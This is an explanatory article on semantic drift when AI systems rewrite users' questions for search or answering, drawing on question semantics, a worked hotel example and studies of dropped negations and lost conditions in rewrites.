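# Semantic drift when language models rewrite a user's question

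## How and why AI systems rewrite questions

Query rewriting is the step in which an AI system turns a user's question into different text before it searches for an answer or writes one. Chatbots with web search do this, as do many tools that companies use to search their own documents. The user normally doesn't see the rewritten text.

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT may rewrite the question "What are some good restaurants near me?" for a user in San Francisco. ChatGPT estimates the user's area from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and sends a search provider the query "top restaurants San Francisco". If the user once mentioned being vegan and the memory feature is on, the query may instead be "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Rewriting is useful here because a provider that doesn't know where the user is can't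 interpret "near me", but it also adds words the user didn't type, such as "top", "vegan" and "San Francisco".

The original question is what the user typed or said, read together with the conversation so far. The rewrite is the question the system uses in place of the original or beside it. The rewriter produces the rewrite and may be a separate model or an early step in the answering model's response. The answering system receives the rewrite and may be a search engine, a database, a language model or a combination of these. Semantic drift occurs when the rewrite differs in meaning from the original question in a way that the user didn't ask for and the context doesn't support.

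Developers add a rewriter for several reasons, and the reason largely decides how much the rewriter may change.

### Follow-up questions

People in conversation leave out what earlier turns have supplied. After a remark about a singer's wedding, for example, someone might ask only "When?", which is useless as a search query without the remark. A rewriter adds the missing information to produce a standalone question, one that a reader can understand without the conversation.

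Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Can You Unpack That?*, defined the task precisely and built a dataset for it, CANARD. The rewriter receives a topic, the earlier questions and answers, and the next question. Its rewrite is valid if a correct answer to the rewrite alone also correctly answers the original question read with its history. In one conversation about the singer Anna Vissi, "What happened in 1983?" becomes "What happened to Anna Vissi in 1983?" Because the answer is that she married the composer Nikos Karvelas, the next question, "Did they have any children?", becomes "Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together?" After the answer mentions a daughter, the rewrite of "Did she have any other children?" has to replace the pronoun with a name and also add "other than her daughter Sofia".

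This use leaves the rewriter little freedom. Elgohary and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles, which produced 40,527 rewrites. They told the workers to keep the sentence structure, copy phrases from the original where they could, and avoid words that the conversation had not mentioned. The task takes more than replacing pronouns, although just over half of the questions in the source conversations contain one. When the researchers replaced the first pronoun with the title of the article, only about a third of the results came close to the human rewrite.

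Standalone questions are practical because they work with answering systems that weren't built for conversation. *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2020) tested one rewriter, trained on CANARD, in two settings. In the first, the answering system had to find the answer in a given Wikipedia article. In the second, it had to search about 38 million text passages. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) describes an alternative to rewriting, a system trained on CANARD to produce structured representations of questions.

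### Wording for document search

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a collection of documents, then gives the best passages to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. If the search misses the right passage, the model has to answer without it.

Cloudflare's *Query rewriting*, the documentation of a commercial search service, gives the order of events when a developer switches rewriting on:

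1. The service sends the original question to a language model, together with instructions for rewriting it.
2. The model returns a rewrite.
3. A second model converts the rewrite into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another.
4. The service compares that embedding with those of the stored documents and retrieves the nearest ones.

A language model then writes the answer. During the search, the rewrite has taken the place of the original question.

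Systems rewrite questions this way because of vocabulary mismatch, where users and documents describe the same thing in different words. A user may complain that something "keeps failing", while the relevant manual uses the terms "authentication" and "time-out". The rewriter is therefore meant to add words that the user never used, which CANARD's crowdworkers were not allowed to do.

Microsoft's *Rewrite queries with semantic ranker in Azure AI Search (Preview)* describes a more cautious design that searches with both the original question and the rewrites. For "newer hotel near the water with a great restaurant", the rewriter produces five versions, including "new waterfront hotels with top-rated eateries" and "new water-side hotels with top-rated restaurants". The search returns the Ocean Water Resort & Spa, as does Microsoft's sample search without rewriting, so the example illustrates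 how rewriting works but doesn't show that it improves the results.

To find out whether there is a gain, researchers use collections of test questions for which people have already judged which documents are relevant. A common score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the first ten results put relevant documents at the top. Each relevant document earns credit, divided by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one, so that lower places earn less. The score is the total credit divided by the best total possible. If a question has a single relevant document, the arithmetic is short:

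- The document comes first: 1 / log₂(2) = 1.00
- The document comes third: 1 / log₂(4) = 0.50

*A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, submitted to a 2026 conference, used this score to compare ten methods of rewriting queries with language models. The methods fall into three families. Keyword methods such as GenQR prompt the model for extra search terms and append them to the question. Document-level methods prompt it for text that resembles an answer; Query2Doc appends one passage, and MuGI generates five. Even a factually wrong passage can add vocabulary used in the documents that hold the right answer. Corpus-grounded methods first retrieve text from the collection. LameR, for instance, searches with the original question and gives the model the top ten results before it writes anything, while CSQE adds relevant sentences from the top ten to passages that the model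 generates.

The results depend heavily on the search engine behind the rewriter. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. SPLADE is a neural method that adds related terms by itself, and BGE compares embeddings. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, on 43 web-search questions, the study reported these nDCG@10 scores:

| Search method | Original question | GenQR | MuGI | CSQE |
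|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.548 | 0.695 | 0.690 |
| SPLADE | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.694 |
| BGE | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.735 | 0.755 |

Rewriting improves word matching a great deal, bringing it roughly to where the neural methods began. The rewrites in the table lower SPLADE's score, as did every language-model method in the comparison on a second set of 54 questions. Forty-three questions is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a search engine that already matches different words with similar meanings benefits less from a rewriter that does the same. Consistent with this, Microsoft claimed a gain of 4 points on the version of the score that counts only three results in *Introducing an improved generative query engine with query rewriting*, and said that rewriting helps most with term-based indexes.

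The score measures only the documents, so a MuGI rewrite, which consists largely of invented passages, can score well without resembling a question.

### Restating a question before answering it

A rewriter can also prepare a question for a language model that will answer it directly. The rewrite is meant to fix a question that is ill-formed, or at least one that a person understands at once but a model misinterprets. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the question "Was Barack Obama born in an even day?" GPT-4 answered no, reasoning that August 4 was an even date but an odd day. When they added the line "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond" after the question, GPT-4 restated it as one about an even-numbered day of the month and answered yes.

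Deng and colleagues had four aims for this prompt. They wanted the model to improve the question while keeping its original context, and to phrase it more like the questions that models handle well. They also wanted to add a step of thinking that a model told to reason step by step would not take by itself. Finally, they wanted people to be able to see from the restatement how the model understood the question.

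In a two-step variant, one model only rephrases the question, with the instruction to "maintain all information in the original question". The same model or another one then receives both the original question and the rewrite, and must use its answer to the rewrite to answer the original. As in Microsoft's hotel search, the original question remains available after the rewrite.

On 105 questions about whether someone was born on an even day, the one-line prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 54% to 93%. Its average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%. Deng and colleagues chose several of those tasks because earlier research had found GPT-4 bad at them, and some of the original questions were odd. On a standard commonsense test, which they considered well worded already, the gain was little more than one percentage point. The experiments date from October 2023, so they don't show how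 much a current model gains from restating a question.

### Improving a chatbot user's prompt

A user who wants a long research report may type a one-line request that is clear but lacks the detail the model needs. OpenAI's developer guide to deep research, a feature that searches many sources and writes a report, describes how ChatGPT handles this. An intermediate model first asks the user about preferences, goals and constraints. An intermediate model then combines the original request with the user's replies into a more detailed prompt. The deep research model starts work after it receives that prompt.

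Developers who use the same models through OpenAI's programming interface have to build this step themselves. The guide includes sample instructions for a rewriter, with a request for research on surfboards as the input. The output should be a set of instructions written in the first person, from the user's point of view. The rewriter must keep every detail the user gave. If the user left out something essential, the rewriter must mark the point as open rather than invent a value. A surfboard request that mentions no budget should therefore come out longer, with an added line that any budget will do.

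That rule is stricter than it looks, because the last model in the chain does not produce clarifying questions. According to OpenAI, it starts researching from the input it receives.

### Where rewriting runs, and who can see it

Large consumer products rewrite questions without any request from the user. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question when it turns to an outside search provider, and may send several queries in a row. A biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer might set off a search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results arrive, another for "CHS-114 conference 2025". OpenAI's help page explains how to open an answer's sources but mentions no way to see the queries. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* describes a similar process, in which AI Mode, the company's AI search, breaks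 a question into subtopics and issues many queries on the user's behalf "behind the scenes".

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is more open. It builds a query for the Bing search engine from a few words of the prompt or of an uploaded file, and a button below the response shows the exact query. Microsoft says this helps users understand how Copilot interpreted their prompt. But as of February 2025, according to Microsoft, the queries stayed visible for only 24 hours and did not appear in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint.

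Developers can choose whether to use rewriting in Cloudflare's and Microsoft's search services, though Microsoft's rewriting feature is still in preview. A debug setting in Azure returns the rewrites, but Microsoft advises against using it in a live product because it slows searches. On a hotel site that follows this advice, a traveller would see the hotels but not the five queries that helped to find them.

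### Query drift

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, worried about altered queries long before language models wrote them. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2026) traces the history from the Rocchio algorithm, which adjusts a query using documents marked as relevant or irrelevant. Pseudo-relevance feedback works without marked documents. It runs the query once, treats the top results as relevant, adds characteristic terms from them to the query and searches again. RM3 is a well-known method of this kind.

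This assumption can be wrong. If someone searches for the speed of a jaguar and the first results are about cars, the method adds words like "engine", and the second search moves further from the animal. This movement away from the searcher's topic is called query drift. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* reports figures that show it. RM3 raised the BM25 score slightly on the 43 ordinary web questions, from 0.506 to 0.522, but lowered it from 0.285 to 0.251 on a set of 50 hard ones, where the first results were poor.

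Most of the newer methods draw the extra words from what a language model already knows, so they do not depend on a first search, but drift remains a problem. V and colleagues found that as GenQR added more reformulations of a question, the share of relevant documents among the first hundred results rose and then steadily fell, because stray reformulations brought in irrelevant material. They argue that the newer methods still have the old problem but lack the feedback from search results that earlier methods relied on to limit it.

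All of this work detects drift by its effect on the results. This approach catches a query about jaguars that has turned into one about cars, but it is much less suited to catching a rewrite that stays on topic and finds plausible documents while slightly changing the question.

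## When a rewritten question still asks the same thing

A rewritten question still asks the same thing if it has the same correct answers as the original under every possible set of facts compatible with the conversation. Otherwise, there is semantic drift. A rewrite that only spells out information already in the conversation causes no drift.

### Defining a question by its answers

The test comes from the study of what questions mean in philosophy and linguistics. Someone who understands a statement knows what would make it true, but questions are neither true nor false. In 1958 the philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed that a question's meaning lies in its possible answers. *Questions*, a chapter by Groenendijk and Stokhof in a logic handbook, sets out his three principles. The first is that an answer is a statement, even if the speaker shortens it to one word. The second is that the possible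 answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The third is that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer, which is why people can understand a question about hotels in a town they have never visited.

In their earlier lecture notes, *Partitioning Logical Space* (1990), Groenendijk and Stokhof treat a question as a way of sorting all possible situations into groups. Two situations belong to the same group if the question has the same complete answer in both. "Does the Alder Hotel charge for breakfast?" makes two groups. Asking which of ten hotels meet a requirement makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, because each hotel either meets it or doesn't. If the user has already ruled out four of the hotels, 2⁶ = 64 groups remain. Groenendijk and Stokhof allow for this by counting only the situations that fit what the questioner already knows. The phrase "compatible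 with the conversation" sets the same limit in the test for equivalence.

They also define a one-way relation between questions, entailment. "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", because every true and complete answer to the first also answers the second. Equivalence requires entailment in both directions. Elgohary and colleagues' criterion for a valid rewrite requires only that a correct answer to the rewrite also correctly answer the original. Taken literally, it would accept a rewrite that asks which hotels have free breakfast and when each was built. A full answer would contain everything the user wanted, but a search might miss a good page that gives no construction dates.

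### Ten hotels

Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that they can walk for at most ten minutes with their luggage, and then asks, "Which hotels near the station do not charge for breakfast?" The town has ten hotels, all of which serve breakfast.

| Hotel | Walk from station | Breakfast | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 min | free | yes |
| Birch | 5 min | free | yes |
| Cedar | 8 min | free | yes |
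| Dogwood | 4 min | extra charge | no |
| Elm | 6 min | extra charge | no |
| Fir | 9 min | extra charge | no |
| Gorse | 14 min | free | no |
| Hazel | 20 min | free | yes |
| Ivy | 18 min | extra charge | no |
| Juniper | 25 min | extra charge | yes |

The correct answer is the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar. Small changes in the rewrite produce quite different lists:

| Rewrite | Answer | Compared with the original |
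|---|---|---|
| Which hotels within ten minutes' walk of the station serve free breakfast? | Alder, Birch, Cedar | identical |
| Which hotels within five minutes' walk of the station serve free breakfast? | Alder, Birch | smaller |
| Which hotels do not charge for breakfast? | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Gorse, Hazel | larger |
| Which hotels within five minutes' walk of the station serve breakfast? | Alder, Birch, Dogwood | overlapping |
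| Which hotels near the station charge for breakfast? | Dogwood, Elm, Fir | opposite |

The smaller answer omits the Cedar, but both hotels it lists are suitable. Leaving out the station adds two hotels that are too far away, and the traveller can't tell from the list which three of the five are close. The overlapping answer both omits the Cedar and includes the Dogwood, which charges. If the rewrite drops the word "not", every hotel in the answer is wrong.

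A theory that compares questions only by their complete answers can treat a question and its opposite as equivalent. Groenendijk and Stokhof compare "Who of John, Bill, and Mary will go to the party?" with the question of which of the three will not go. A complete answer to either question also answers the other: if only John and Mary are going, Bill is the only one who isn't. But the short reply "John and Mary" means that they are going if it answers the first question, and that they aren't if it answers the second. They conclude that a full theory must also account for which property the question is about, going or not going.

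Search systems usually return a list, so the short reply is the one that matters for them. A traveller who knew all six hotels near the station could infer from "only the Dogwood, the Elm and the Fir charge" that the other three don't charge for breakfast. Groenendijk and Stokhof note that the two questions are equivalent only if everyone knows the full range of candidates, and a stranger in town doesn't. In any case, a traveller who saw three names below a question about free breakfast would assume that those hotels offer it.

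Two yes-or-no questions can depend on the same facts but take opposite answers. If breakfast is free at the Alder, the answer to "Does the Alder charge for breakfast?" is "no", but the answer to "Is breakfast free at the Alder?" is "yes". A system that rewrites the first question as the second will mislead the user if it replies only "Yes" rather than in a full sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives a milder case, in which the same information resolves "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?", but only the shorter question can be answered "yes" or "no". A comparison of the original question and its rewrite therefore has to use answers in the form the user will receive.

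When a system sends several queries for one question, as Google's AI Mode does, the test applies to the queries as a set. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that any non-trivial question breaks down into yes-or-no questions. The traveller's question is equivalent to a set of ten queries, each about whether one hotel is within ten minutes' walk and serves free breakfast. No single query is equivalent to it, and neither is the set if the query about the Cedar is missing.

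### Wording, meaning, coincidence and purpose

A rewritten question can match the original in wording, meaning, answer or purpose, and people easily mistake one kind of match for another.

A rewriter can lose a question's meaning even if it copies every word. If it sends the traveller's sentence to a search engine without the conversation, the query doesn't specify which town the station is in or that "near" means ten minutes on foot. Even within a conversation, the wording of a why-question may not settle its meaning. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a why-question is incomplete until one knows what contrast the asker has in mind. Someone who asks "Why does the Dogwood charge for breakfast?" may want to know why the Dogwood does so when the Alder doesn't, or why it charges for breakfast and not for parking. The explanations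 would have little in common. A rewrite can also keep the meaning while changing much of the traveller's wording, as the ten-minute rewrite in the table does.

In the hotel table, "Which hotels near the station have a pool?" has the same answer as the traveller's question (the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar), but only by coincidence. If the Cedar drained its pool tomorrow, the answers would differ. The questions aren't equivalent, because equivalent questions must have the same answer in every situation, not only the actual one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, about systems that turn conversations into database queries. If the user has withdrawn a request and the final result is right, the result alone can't show whether the system accounted for the withdrawal or produced the right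 query by chance.

A rewritten question can return different results and still mean the same thing. A word-matching search method such as BM25 may return different pages for "free breakfast" and "complimentary breakfast", although a person would accept the same hotels for both.

Purpose is harder to separate from meaning. Groenendijk and Stokhof imagine a tourist who asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" She needs only one shop, but someone planning a distribution network for foreign newspapers could ask the same question and need every shop. They argue that the sentence has two meanings, and that the purpose helps to decide which one applies. They reject the view that it always means "every shop" and that the tourist settles for part of the answer, because "not at that department store" is also part of the full answer and is useless to her.

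How much harm a narrower rewrite of the hotel question does depends on why the user is asking. A traveller who needs one bed tonight can take the Alder without knowing about the Cedar, but someone compiling a guide would have an incomplete list. Even for the traveller, the five-minute rewrite isn't equivalent to the original question. If the Alder and the Birch began to charge for breakfast, the answer to the rewrite would be that there are no such hotels, even though the Cedar, eight minutes away, still served free breakfast.

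### Hard cases

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which hotels are near the station, and then asks, "Which of them do not charge for breakfast?" Replacing "them" with "the hotels near the station" usually gives an equivalent question. But if the chatbot had named only the Alder, the Birch, the Dogwood and the Elm, "them" may mean those four, and the rewritten question would also include the Cedar, a nearby hotel the chatbot left out. Whether that is drift depends on what the traveller meant by "them", which can't be determined from the grammar.

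Correcting a typo usually preserves the question, as when "chrage" becomes "charge". It is harder to tell when the possible typo is a valid word, as in "Which hotels near the station do now charge for breakfast?" If the traveller has just complained about paying for breakfast, "now" is almost certainly a slip for "not", and correcting it restores the intended question. Without such a remark, the correction may reverse the meaning of a question that contained no mistake.

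A question may also assume something false. "When did the Cedar stop charging for breakfast?" assumes that the Cedar once charged, but suppose it never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a reply that denies such an assumption a corrective answer. Most theorists don't count it among the direct answers to the question, but a user with the false belief needs it. If a rewriter removes the assumption and produces "Does the Cedar charge for breakfast?", the true answer is "no", which leaves the false belief in place. This rewrite has drifted because it can be answered without either a date or the correction. "When, if ever, did the Cedar stop charging for breakfast?" is better because it allows for both kinds of answer.

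A vague question leaves choices open. If the traveller hadn't mentioned ten minutes, it would be unclear whether the Gorse, fourteen minutes away, counted as "near". A rewriter that changes "near" to "within five minutes" excludes hotels that the original question would allow. This is drift even though five minutes is a reasonable reading, because the traveller didn't choose it and nothing in the conversation points to it. A rewriter can avoid this by keeping "near", or by asking for each hotel's distance so that the traveller can decide. Similarly, under OpenAI's sample instructions for deep research, the rewriter should leave an unstated budget open.

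Many rewrites are search phrases, not questions. Applying the test to them means asking what a document would need to establish to satisfy the phrase. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user who left a company three years ago asks whether they can still recover their contributions to a housing provident fund, a savings scheme for housing. The model searches for regulations on "withdrawal time limits after resignation". The paper classes this as query drift because the search returned material on standard withdrawals and missed the provisions on recovering contributions from a former employer. That judgement depends on recovery and withdrawal being separate procedures in law. If they were the same, a page about time limits would be what the user needed, and dropping the three years from the search would do little harm, since the user could compare them with the limit.

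A rewrite can drift from the user's question even when it leads to a helpful suggestion. Suppose the traveller wants to save money. The Dogwood charges for breakfast, but a room and breakfast there cost £70 together, while the cheapest room at the three hotels with free breakfast costs £85. A rewriter that guessed the motive might search for the lowest total price for a room and breakfast near the station, and find the Dogwood. That could help the traveller, but the rewrite has drifted because the Dogwood is not a correct answer to the original question. The guess could also be wrong, for example if the traveller's employer pays for the room but not for meals. A system that answers the original question and mentions the Dogwood separately gives the traveller both pieces of information without having to guess.

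Researchers often write about a user's "intent" in such cases, although the system has only the question. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes a test set in which the two deliberately differ. A language model writes user queries that misstate the underlying intent, through faults in intention, premise, parameter or expression, and the researchers run the query and the true intent separately to verify that they don't match. The researchers can do this because they know the true intent, but a deployed rewriter has no such check when it departs from the question to serve the intent. V and colleagues define query drift as straying from the user's intent, but their method compares the results with the original query when deciding which reformulations to trust.

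### Two senses of "intent drift"

Recent papers use "intent drift" both for a rewriter's mistake and for something that happens when users change their minds.

*WeFair* (2026), a paper on query rewriting for short-video search, gives the example of a user who types "crepe cake". Their recent searches and viewing suggest that they want videos of people eating, while their older history contains lunch recipes. Adding "eating videos" to the query is therefore right. Adding "how to make" has some support in the history but changes the task, which *WeFair* calls intent drift. It classifies adding a dairy-free restriction, which nothing in the history supports, as hallucination. Both additions are semantic drift, even the one with some support, because old recipe videos don't show that the user wants a recipe now. *WeFair* also notes that leaving "crepe cake" unchanged avoids both errors but still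 fails, because the query alone doesn't specify what the user wants.

For Liu and colleagues, intent drift is the user's own change of mind. They list everything the user has committed to at one point in a conversation, such as filters, sort order and the columns to show, and compare it with the list after a later message. If any earlier item is missing from the later list, intent has drifted. Adding a request doesn't count. They distinguish three kinds of change, which are easy to picture with the hotels:

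- The traveller changes a value: "Actually, fifteen minutes is fine."
- The traveller drops a condition: "Forget about breakfast."
- The traveller wants different information about the same hotels: "Give me their phone numbers instead of their names."

None of these is semantic drift. The original question is always read in light of the conversation so far, including anything the user has taken back. If the user asked for ten minutes and later said "fifteen minutes is fine", a rewrite that says fifteen is equivalent to the original question, and the answer should now include the Gorse. A rewrite that still says ten has drifted, although it would have been correct one message earlier.

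In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use "intent drift" to describe cases where something the user has replaced or withdrawn still influences the answer. They turned ordinary tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and other areas into conversations in which a simulated user adds, deletes and replaces requirements. They then compared the results with those for the same final task stated in one message. Eight recent models completely solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final version directly, but 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes.

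To check whether length alone lowered scores, the researchers also tested conversations with as many messages but no revisions. The average task score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while the matching conversations with revisions scored 0.469. Most of the loss therefore comes from the revisions, not the length. The study scores final answers and actions, so it doesn't show how often a separate rewriter would keep an outdated condition. But a rewriter that turns a conversation into a standalone question must also work out which requirements still hold.

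### Whether any rewrite is perfectly equivalent

One can object that no two wordings mean exactly the same thing, so every rewrite would count as drift. The hotel example lends this objection some support. An eleventh hotel, five minutes from the station, might include breakfast in the room price and set that price £10 higher to cover it. It would not charge for breakfast on the bill, but whether it serves "free breakfast" would be debatable. So even the rewrite that matched the original on all ten hotels could differ from it on another.

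A difference between two wordings matters only if it changes which answers are acceptable. A traveller who wants to avoid an extra bill in the morning would accept the eleventh hotel under either wording, so the two are equivalent for that traveller. A journalist investigating hidden breakfast costs would need to distinguish between them. Differences in tone, length or word order almost never change which answers are acceptable, but most people would agree at once that a missing "not" does.

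This reply makes the test usable but less precise, because someone has to judge what is acceptable. That is hardest for what Groenendijk and Stokhof call open questions, such as "What are questions?", which have no fixed list of possible answers to compare and whose answers are more or less helpful rather than true or false. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are open, such as how to spend an afternoon near the station. One can still compare the conditions in the original and the rewrite, here the afternoon and the station.

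Hamblin claimed that knowing a question amounts to knowing what counts as an answer. *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014) concludes that this holds only for part of a question's meaning, and that understanding a question is a matter of degree. If so, we would expect some pairs of questions to be neither clearly equivalent nor clearly different, and human annotators do disagree about equivalence. The traveller's question and the rewrite about free breakfast become such a pair once the eleventh hotel opens, unless the traveller has said why the charge matters.

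## Dropped negations and conditions

An omission is semantic drift in which the rewrite drops a condition or negation from the original question. The rewrite usually still makes sense, so anyone who reads only the rewrite has no reason to suspect that something is missing.

The table gives an example of each main kind. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) uses the tulip question to illustrate exclusion. The other questions and all six rewrites are invented.

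| What the rewrite omits | Original question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit negation | Which painkillers should I not take with alcohol? | painkillers to take with alcohol |
| Exclusion | What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands? | flowers that grow in the Netherlands |
| Implicit negation | Which airlines refuse to carry cats in the cabin? | airlines that carry cats in the cabin |
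| Number or date | Which countries raised sales tax by more than two points after 2020? | countries that raised sales tax |
| Output requirement | List the deepest lakes in Finland, with the area of each. | deepest lakes in Finland |
| Who does what to whom | Can a tenant end a lease early? | ending a tenant's lease early |

As with the hotels, dropping a whole condition does less damage than dropping only the word that reverses it. The flower search lost its whole condition and still finds daffodils and hyacinths, but the painkiller search lost only the reversing word and now returns drugs that are safe with alcohol. Someone who read the results as a list of drugs to avoid would skip the safe ones and might take a dangerous one.

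The lake rewrite retrieves the right lakes but not their areas. The lease rewrite keeps every important word of the question, but it could come from either a tenant who wants to leave or a landlord who wants a tenant out.

A rewrite can be correct even if it lacks a phrase the user wrote. The user may have withdrawn the condition, or the rewriter may have expressed it in other words, which happens often with negation.

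### Negation without the word "not"

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts the forms of negation that a search system has to handle. The obvious ones are "no", "not" and "none", and exclusions such as "besides". Prefixes and suffixes can also negate a word, as in "non-refundable" or "sugar-free". Words like "refuse", "avoid" and "lack" are negative by their meaning. Some pairs of words, such as "slow" and "fast", are opposites although neither is negative by itself.

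A rewriter can switch between these forms of negation without changing the meaning, as when "do not charge for breakfast" becomes "free breakfast". Petcu and colleagues built their test data this way, using a model to rephrase passages that lacked the form of negation they wanted, for example with "impossible" in place of "not possible". A program that counted how often "not" disappears from rewrites would therefore mistake some harmless rewordings for dropped negations.

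It would also miss real ones, because a rewrite can keep a negation but attach it to the wrong thing. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) studies systems that turn ordinary questions into SQL database queries. It includes a question asking what percentage of carcinogenic molecules "does not contain fluorine". If a rewriter turned this into "percentage of carcinogenic molecules with non-fluorine atoms", the negation would remain, but the answer would be close to 100% because nearly every molecule has some atom other than fluorine.

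Sometimes the scope of the negation is unclear in the original question. In another of their examples, the user wants invoices that have transactions "without the type 'Payment'". This could mean invoices with no payment at all, or invoices with at least one transaction that isn't a payment. On the test database, the first reading returns four invoices and the second returns seven. A rewriter that picks one reading keeps the negation but makes a choice that should be the user's.

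### Rewriting a request compared with adding a sentence

Xu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether rewriting loses conditions. Most of their study concerns choices that users leave open and models make without telling them. In this experiment, the user has already said which interpretation they want, and the system has to pass that on.

One of their requests concerns the average rental price of films per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the daily prices is (3 + 1) / 2 = $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average rental period gives 6 / 4 = $1.50. The request also covers the average replacement cost of the films in each age rating and a comparison of each rating's daily price with the average across ratings.

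If the user wants the calculation that gives $1.50, the system can keep the original request and add "Divide the average price by the average duration." It can also rewrite the request to include that choice, as in this invented example: "For each rating, what is the average price divided by the average rental period?" The rewrite specifies the right calculation but omits the replacement cost and the comparison.

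Many systems rewrite the user's request. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's data assistant Cortex Analyst rewrites each follow-up as a standalone question, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent rephrases every question. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building applications on language models, offer components that condense a conversation into a standalone question.

For the comparison, the researchers used 204 sets of requests about 12 databases. Each set contains an open request, which fits two interpretations, and a specific request for each interpretation. They drew 363 interpretations at random and tested four models, two from the Claude family (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two from the GPT-6 family (Sol and Luna). The instructions for writing SQL stayed the same, but the request came in four versions:

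- **Original specific request:** it states the user's choice from the start.
- **Added sentence:** the open request stays unchanged, and one sentence after it describes the chosen interpretation.
- **Single-interpretation rewrite:** the model rewrites the open request to express the chosen interpretation, which it has been told. The prompt comes from disambiguate-then-parse, an earlier method that lists the interpretations of a question and answers each one.
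- **Standalone question:** the model condenses the open request and the chosen interpretation into one question, using LangChain's prompt.

The researchers then ran each SQL query and compared its result with the correct one. With the added sentence, the queries returned the correct result for 80.7% of the interpretations, and the original specific requests did about equally well. The single-interpretation rewrite scored 8.5 points lower and the standalone question 10.5 points lower, or about 31 and 38 of the 363 interpretations. If the versions were equally good, gaps this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The smaller models, Haiku and Luna, had the largest drops in accuracy.

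The rewrites seldom lost the user's choice, even though that was the new information. A judge model examined the cases where the original specific request led to a correct result and the rewrite led to a wrong one, and it found the choice missing in only 12% of them. The other rewrites had most often lost a formula, an output column or a join (the step that matches rows in one table with rows in another). A missing column is fairly easy to notice, but a changed formula is harder to catch because it still produces a believable number.

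The same pattern appeared with 85 questions from BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. A simulated user followed each question with a sentence that resolved an ambiguity, such as whether to return all the rows that tie for last place. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol answered 58.2% correctly when this sentence was added to the original question, and 47.6% when the model first rewrote the two as a standalone question. The rewrites kept the user's clarification but lost other parts of the question.

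These results have some limits. The researchers had planned to compare each version with the original specific request, and decided to make comparisons with the added sentence only after seeing half the results. This would be more worrying if the added sentence had scored much higher than the original request, but the two scored about the same. The requests are also long and full of calculations, so a rewrite can lose more from them than from a typical question to a chatbot. Only one of the 204 sets tests the meaning of a negation, so the experiment is strong evidence about lost formulas and columns but weak evidence about lost negations.

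### Why conditions go missing

Xu and colleagues suggest that a rewrite can lose any requirement because it is a new copy of the request. They ran into this problem while building their tests, when they had a model write three requests that were meant to be identical except for one choice. When the model wrote the requests directly, it kept all the shared requirements in only 32 of 60 drafts, often changing something else, such as a filter. When it worked from a plan that listed those requirements, it kept them in 52. This is the best-tested of the proposed causes, and it applies to every kind of condition.

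Compressing a question into keywords may make the problem worse. A rewriter producing a short search query keeps the words that identify the topic, mostly nouns and names. Words such as "not", "without" and "after" are so common that they barely affect a BM25 ranking. "Can I take this medicine without food?" then becomes "medicine food", which describes the topic reasonably well but no longer contains the question.

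The evidence on compression is indirect. The same text-to-SQL study used 111 open requests to test disambiguate-then-parse, a method that writes each interpretation of a request as a short question. Sonnet 5.5 produced correct queries for both interpretations of 64 requests when it worked from the requests themselves, but only 10 when it worked from the short questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the method's poor coverage on these requests to requirements that the short questions left out. But they didn't test the same questions at different lengths, so shortness may not be the only reason.

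Shortening a question can also make answers less accurate even when the meaning survives. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that decide when to search. Rewrites by people were much shorter than the original questions and kept most of their meaning, but they led to less accurate answers, in some cases about as inaccurate as answers to questions with spelling errors. Lower accuracy after shortening therefore doesn't prove that the rewrite dropped a condition.

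The loss of a word doesn't by itself show that a rewrite has made search results worse. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a language model rewrote 648 questions about finance, and nearly all the rewrites dropped at least one original word and added a new one. This was true of 96.0% of the rewrites that made the search results worse, 95.9% of those that improved them and 95.3% of those that made no difference. The effect depends on which words disappear, and a count of changed words doesn't show that.

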